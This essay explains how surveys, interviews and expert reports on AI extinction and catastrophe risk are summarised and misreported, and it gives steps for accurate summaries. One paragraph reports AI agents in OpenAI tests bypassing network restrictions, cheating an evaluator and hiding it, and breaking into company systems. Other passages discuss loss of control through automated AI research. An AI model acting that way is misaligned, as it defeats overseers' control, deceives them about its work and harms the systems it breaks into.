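Interviewers can ask people what they mean and why they believe it, which a vote or a signature doesn't record. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

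Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems could design better AI systems, which would design still better ones, until progress no longer depended on people. Participants broadly expected AI to go from assisting programmers to doing research on its own. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how soon, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at AI companies.

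The fact that 20 of the 25 participants held this view does not show that 80% of AI researchers do. Even if the 25 had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%, and this sample was far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, some of them on self-improving AI, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. They asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, which helps with variety, but people who consider the whole subject unimportant rarely publish on it or join its networks.

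The counts also depend on how someone sorts the transcripts. A language model, Claude, helped sort the positions. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced AI systems for research to themselves. In the detailed results on whether companies would release such systems, only 20 participants gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more complicated answers. The two questions may differ, but a reader who sees only "17 of 25" will think the agreement is firmer than the detailed results suggest.

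A "severe and urgent" risk is also not necessarily a risk of extinction. The participants' most frequent concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. They were divided on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if AI crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, and here too people agreed more closely on a policy than on a forecast.

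In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), an essay about the interviews, Field writes that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating one job "above all others: their own". This summary rests on interviews with only seven current and four former employees of those companies, so the paper's own wording, "one of the most severe and urgent AI risks", is safer to quote.

### Expert assessments

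In an expert assessment, a panel reviews the research and writes down what the evidence supports, including where experts disagree. The nearest equivalent to a climate panel report is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and to which more than 100 experts contribute. One risk it covers is loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the 2026 edition, published in February, AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Expert opinion on the likelihood of future loss of control is widely divided, according to the report, with some experts considering it implausible and others a serious possibility.

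Experts who disagree about the future can agree on what current systems can do because they can test them. But such findings go out of date. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Citations of the February finding on current systems should therefore include its date.

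On 21 September 2026, the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI incident, as *Who Can Say No?* also reports. Investigating an incident can establish what AI agents did and which safeguards failed. Such findings are evidence about the danger, but they don't measure how many scientists think extinction is likely, so citing the brief as a UN consensus on extinction risk would be inaccurate.

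Other assessments combine experts' numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in repeated rounds. They came from industry, academia, government and the wider community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). MIT Sloan, whose researchers helped run the study, reports that the experts placed catastrophic risks from AI far above standard tolerability thresholds, the limits people use to decide whether a danger is acceptable. These thresholds come from outside the survey, so nobody could have chosen them to fit the answers. But tolerable levels for catastrophes are usually very low, so experts can agree that a risk is far above the limit even when their estimates of it differ a hundredfold.

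### Which claims recur

Some claims have support from several kinds of source, and others from only one.

| Claim | Where it has support | Limits of that support |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI catastrophes deserves high priority or more effort | ESPAI (70% wanted more priority for safety research), the 2023 statement | Compatible with almost any estimate of the risk |
| Automated AI research could escape human control | *Pacing the Frontier*, the 25 interviews | Academics in the interviews were more sceptical of explosive growth |
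| Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is | ESPAI, XPT, the International AI Safety Report | None of them explains the whole disagreement |
| Frontier development should slow down or stop | The November 2026 survey (more than half) | ESPAI respondents were divided in 2023, and the July 2026 letter seeks only the option |
| Superintelligence should remain banned until scientists agree it is safe | The October 2025 statement | Signatures only, mostly from the public |
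| The risk of extinction or disempowerment is about 5% | ESPAI | A median that hides a wide spread |

Most of the claims that recur across different kinds of sources are about what people should do or about disagreement among experts. For example, 78% of respondents to Field's 2025 survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. No letter or set of interviews discussed here supports a particular probability of extinction.

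A view that recurs across sources is weaker evidence when the same people appear in several of them. Bengio signed the 2023 and 2025 statements and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement and the July 2026 letter. The interviews and the letter drew on employees of the same few companies, who read each other's work and hear the same internal forecasts. Adding up the signatures, interviews and reports would count some opinions two or three times. The widespread disagreement about likelihood is harder to attribute to this overlap, because surveys of thousands of researchers and a months-long tournament with different participants both found it.

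## How to check or write a summary of a survey

Wide disagreement among researchers is hard to fit into a headline. Journalists and campaigners usually reduce it to one number and one group of people, which often changes what the number means and either exaggerates or plays down researchers' concern. Research organisations make similar mistakes.

### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk

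In March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked New York Times readers in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a fatal crash. They based the comparison on a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of those surveyed had put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or more.

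Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, also used the claim in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. Harris said that 50% of AI researchers see "a 10 percent or greater chance that humans go extinct" because we can't control AI, according to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. That headline leaves out the 10%. Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in TIME that half of the field's researchers see "at least a 10% chance" that AI will cause our extinction.

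The figure comes from ESPAI's 2022 round, which had 738 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or disempowerment. Only 162 people answered this question, and 81 of them gave 10% or more.

| Version | Who gave at least 10% | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey result | 81 of 162 respondents | Extinction or disempowerment | Human inability to control AI |
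| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" people | Extinction or disempowerment | Future AI systems |
| Harris's talk | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | Human inability to control AI |
| Tegmark's article | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | AI |

Harari and colleagues kept disempowerment, which the other two left out, but they implied that more than 350 people had given this answer. They also misdescribed the respondents. AI Impacts had invited people with papers at two machine learning conferences, regardless of their seniority or whether they worked for a company.

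"Half" and "10% or more" also just restate the median, which was 10% for this question. The main version of the question, without the phrase about control, had 149 answers and a median of 5%. At least 75 respondents must have answered 5% or less, so at most 74, just under half, can have answered 10% or more. If Harris had used the main version, the equivalent claim would have been that half of researchers see a 5% or greater chance.

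An accurate sentence would be: "In a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, 81 of the 162 people who answered one question saw at least a 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment."

The survey also produced a better-supported figure. Of the 559 respondents to the general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 48%, or about 268 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. An NBC interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed in *Video Link*, came closer to this figure with the statement that "nearly half" of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance.

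### Why 4% is not the response rate

Sundin divides the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted and concludes that the question's response rate was 4%. This counts everyone who didn't see the question as having refused to answer it.

Suppose 1,000 people receive an invitation, 200 take the survey, and each sees one of ten questions, chosen at random. Each question will get about 20 answers. Sundin's method gives every question a response rate of about 2%, although 20% of the people invited took part and nobody skipped a question.

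A fair calculation of a question's response rate divides its answers by the number of invited people who would have seen it if everyone had taken part. The 2022 survey's overall rate of 17% is a little too high for the extinction question, because some people quit partway through. The general question, which wasn't limited to a small random group, got 559 answers, or 13% of those contacted, so about 13% is a reasonable estimate for the extinction question too.

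Sundin makes the same mistake in calculating that 22% of the 738 respondents answered the extinction question and calling this low. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives the same counts but correctly says that AI Impacts put these questions to only some of the respondents.

### Which criticisms survive

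Random assignment explains why only 162 people answered, but it doesn't justify reporting their answers as those of 700. Sundin and Weiss-Blatt are right about this, and also that authors at two conferences are not "AI researchers" in general. With a 13% response rate, the views of most of those authors are unknown. Weiss-Blatt adds that some of the 81 were students, which contradicts the description "top academics", though students who publish at leading conferences are still researchers.

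The small sample matters less now than it did in 2023. With 162 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but when AI Impacts repeated the question in its next round, 51% of 661 respondents gave an answer of 10% or more. So Harris's "half" was a good description of the answers to this version of the question.

Sundin is also right to complain that Harris and others chose the more alarming of two similar questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the gap between the two medians might be due to chance. A writer who reports only the higher figure hides this uncertainty.

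Sundin points out that respondents to the same survey gave extremely good outcomes a higher chance, on average, than extremely bad ones (24% versus 14%). A full summary should mention this, but it doesn't refute the claim about risk, because one person can give substantial probabilities to both outcomes.

Sundin then makes a similar mistake to the one he criticises, writing that twice as many respondents "believed in a good outcome than a bad one". He appears to be comparing the 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance with the 50 who gave an extremely bad one that much. At least 399 of the 559 respondents did neither, so the comparison leaves out most of the group.

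Weiss-Blatt also objected that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. That is no longer true, because the 2025 journal article by Grace and colleagues covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

Another objection, raised by Weiss-Blatt, is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sponsored AI Impacts and that several of its funders worry about extinction from AI. AI Impacts replies that this work has been easy to fund, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias. The funders' views are a good reason to examine the choice of questions, but they don't show that anyone distorted the answers. Weiss-Blatt could analyse those answers independently because AI Impacts had published the anonymised data.

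Sundin also rejects the airplane comparison, because nobody yet knew how to build the kind of AI that might cause extinction. He compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. Engineers who have built and tested a plane know far more about how it might crash than the respondents knew about future AI. But the respondents' lack of knowledge doesn't show that the risk is low, and few passengers would be reassured to hear that nobody could estimate the chance of a crash.

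### Press reports of the 2023 survey

Many reports of the next round presented the median as the researchers' shared view. OODA Loop, a technology news site, linked to a story under the title "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". On the general question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more, so at most about 20% can have answered exactly 5%.

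Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* also confused two questions. It gave 5% as the chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median answer to the question about control was 10%, so respondents seemed less worried than they were.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* attributed the 5% estimate to "over 1,500" researchers. That number seems to be the 58% of 2,704 respondents who answered 5% *or more*. About two-thirds of them gave at least 10%, so BroBible understated their estimates. It also left out the roughly 1,140 people who answered less than 5%.

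Semafor similarly reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat, and that nearly 58% agreed AI "could trigger catastrophic consequences". But someone who gives a 1% chance also thinks AI could do this. Since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, at least 64% thought a catastrophe was possible.

Other summaries give an average without specifying which kind. Felton (2024) wrote in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that "overall, they put the odds at around five percent". A reader could take "overall" to mean the median or the mean. On the main extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

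| Published version | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| Gizmodo: a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes us out | "The median estimate of the chance that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%." |
| BroBible: over 1,500 researchers say there is a 5% chance | "About 1,560 of 2,704 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance." |
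| Semafor: nearly 58% agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe | "At least 64% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some probability, and 58% gave it at least 5%." |
| Felton: overall odds of around 5% | "The median answer to the main question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%." |

A writer can also misreport a median of 5% as "5% of AI researchers expect extinction", which confuses a probability with a share of people. A correct sentence would be "The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance."

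### Reading 3% as a lack of concern

The title of Karanam's article on the UCL survey asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The article correctly says that only 3% were *most* worried about this threat. The title leaves out "most", so it makes a claim about something the survey didn't measure.

By the same reasoning, AI researchers would not be concerned about bias (named by 4.5%), privacy (4.0%), inequality (3.8%) or environmental harm (1.3%), yet only 1.4% wrote that nothing about AI worried them.

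Karanam also notes that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, but its rank depends on how the team divided the answers into categories. If existential risk and "alignment and control" had been one category, it would have included between 4.0% and 7.4% of respondents, depending on how many people were in both, and ranked between joint ninth and fourth.

An accurate sentence would be "In a 2024 survey of 3,718 researchers, 3.4% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, and 4.0% named alignment and control."

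### "Experts agree"

Some summaries don't cite a survey at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins by saying "Experts agree" that the rush to build AI that can improve itself "will rapidly create systems we cannot control, and could cost millions of lives". Further down, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, writes that "most experts believe" we would lose control of such systems. These claims differ, because a majority view is not a consensus, and the institute cites no survey for either.

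Instead, it names some of the people who signed a statement against Anthropic, including Nobel laureates, Fields medallists, founders of AI companies, and the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman. The statement calls for curbing Anthropic's political influence and rejecting its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Someone could sign it because they distrust powerful companies, without being sure that self-improving AI will escape control.

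Other evidence only partly supports the claim. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of 25 researchers counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but calling a risk severe doesn't mean the outcome is certain. An accurate sentence would be: "Prominent authors, scientists and company founders have signed a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI."

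A list of individual probabilities can mislead in a similar way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. It then says AI's most influential figures have echoed this position for years, citing Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25%).

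In 2023, 53% of the respondents to ESPAI's main question put the risk below 10%, but someone who saw only these names could conclude that people who understand AI put it at 10% or more. A writer could just as easily choose a few prominent sceptics and make the risk seem negligible. Axios's figures are best presented as the opinions of the people named, with a survey result beside them to show how typical those opinions are.

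### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results of LEAP, its monthly survey, and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each one was.

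A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote may think the candidate has almost no chance of winning. Similarly, suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both answer 23%, but only the second sees a 23% chance of clearly rapid progress.

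Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected to the wording. One co-author at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, partly because asking what other people will say lets the organisers reward good forecasts. By early December, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to read that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that events most closely match the rapid scenario.

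The original wording could also have distorted estimates of risk. In LEAP's 2026 survey on AI catastrophes, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Anyone who combined these figures with a "23% chance of rapid progress" would have used a number the experts never gave.

### When a short message becomes false

The best defence of these summaries is that short messages, such as a headline of about a dozen words, have to leave things out, and that the concern behind them is real. Katja Grace told a reporter, in remarks quoted by OODA Loop, that the exact percentage is much less informative than researchers' "general belief in a non-minuscule risk". Accurate numbers would hardly have weakened Harris's argument, because most passengers would refuse to board a plane whether 50% or 47% of the engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash.

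This is a good reason to leave details out, but not to replace them with false ones. Felton's headline, that many AI researchers think there is a chance AI could destroy humanity, omits every number and is still true. Gizmodo's headline is about as long but doesn't match what most respondents answered. "Most AI researchers surveyed see at least 5% risk of catastrophe" is one word shorter than Gizmodo's headline and is accurate, because Grace and colleagues found that a majority gave 5% or more on each of their four questions.

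A short summary becomes false when it leads readers to a conclusion that the full results contradict. A headline can leave out the response rate, which readers can look up, but "scientists say 5%" is unacceptable because it suggests agreement where the survey found a wide spread. The same standard applies to reassuring summaries such as "Only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction," which the UCL survey didn't show.

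False details can also hurt the cause they are meant to help. The errors about the 2022 survey gave critics something easy to attack. Weiss-Blatt called for corrections from the New York Times and TIME, and also described the survey itself as unreliable, although its own report gave the results correctly.

### Writing an accurate summary

These steps work for writing a summary, and for checking one against the original report.

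1. **Find the exact question.** Note the outcome, the cause, any time limit and anything respondents had to assume. If the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, the summary should say so.
2. **Name the people and the date.** "Respondents who had published at leading AI venues, in October 2023" is accurate, while "scientists" is not. Give the response rate if there is room.
3. **Count the answers to that question.** The total number of respondents can be several times larger.
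4. **Give the median with the spread.** The range of the middle half or the middle 90% of answers will do. If only the mean is available, call it the mean.
5. **State what share accepted a precise claim.** Keep the words "at least", and don't turn a share of people into a probability or a probability into a share.
6. **Compare the other versions of the question.** If they gave different results, report the difference instead of choosing the most dramatic or most comforting one.
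7. **Write "consensus" only if the claim meets the checklist** for the claim, the community, the share who accept it, the evidence and independence.

Applied to ESPAI's 2023 round, the steps lead to a paragraph like this:

> In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 15% of those it could reach responded. It asked about half the respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, and 47% of these respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Two other versions of the question had medians of 5% and 10%. Many respondents therefore took the risk seriously, but there was no scientific consensus on its size. Those who did not respond may have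 different views, and the answers are personal estimates whose accuracy nobody can yet check.

The paragraph uses the main question because it had the most answers of the three extinction versions and wasn't limited to a particular cause or period. The answers are too far apart to show a consensus on the size of the risk, so the paragraph rules one out.

A one-sentence summary can leave out the response rate, the number of answers and the other versions, but it should keep the date, the full outcome and the disagreement: "In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, but their answers varied widely."
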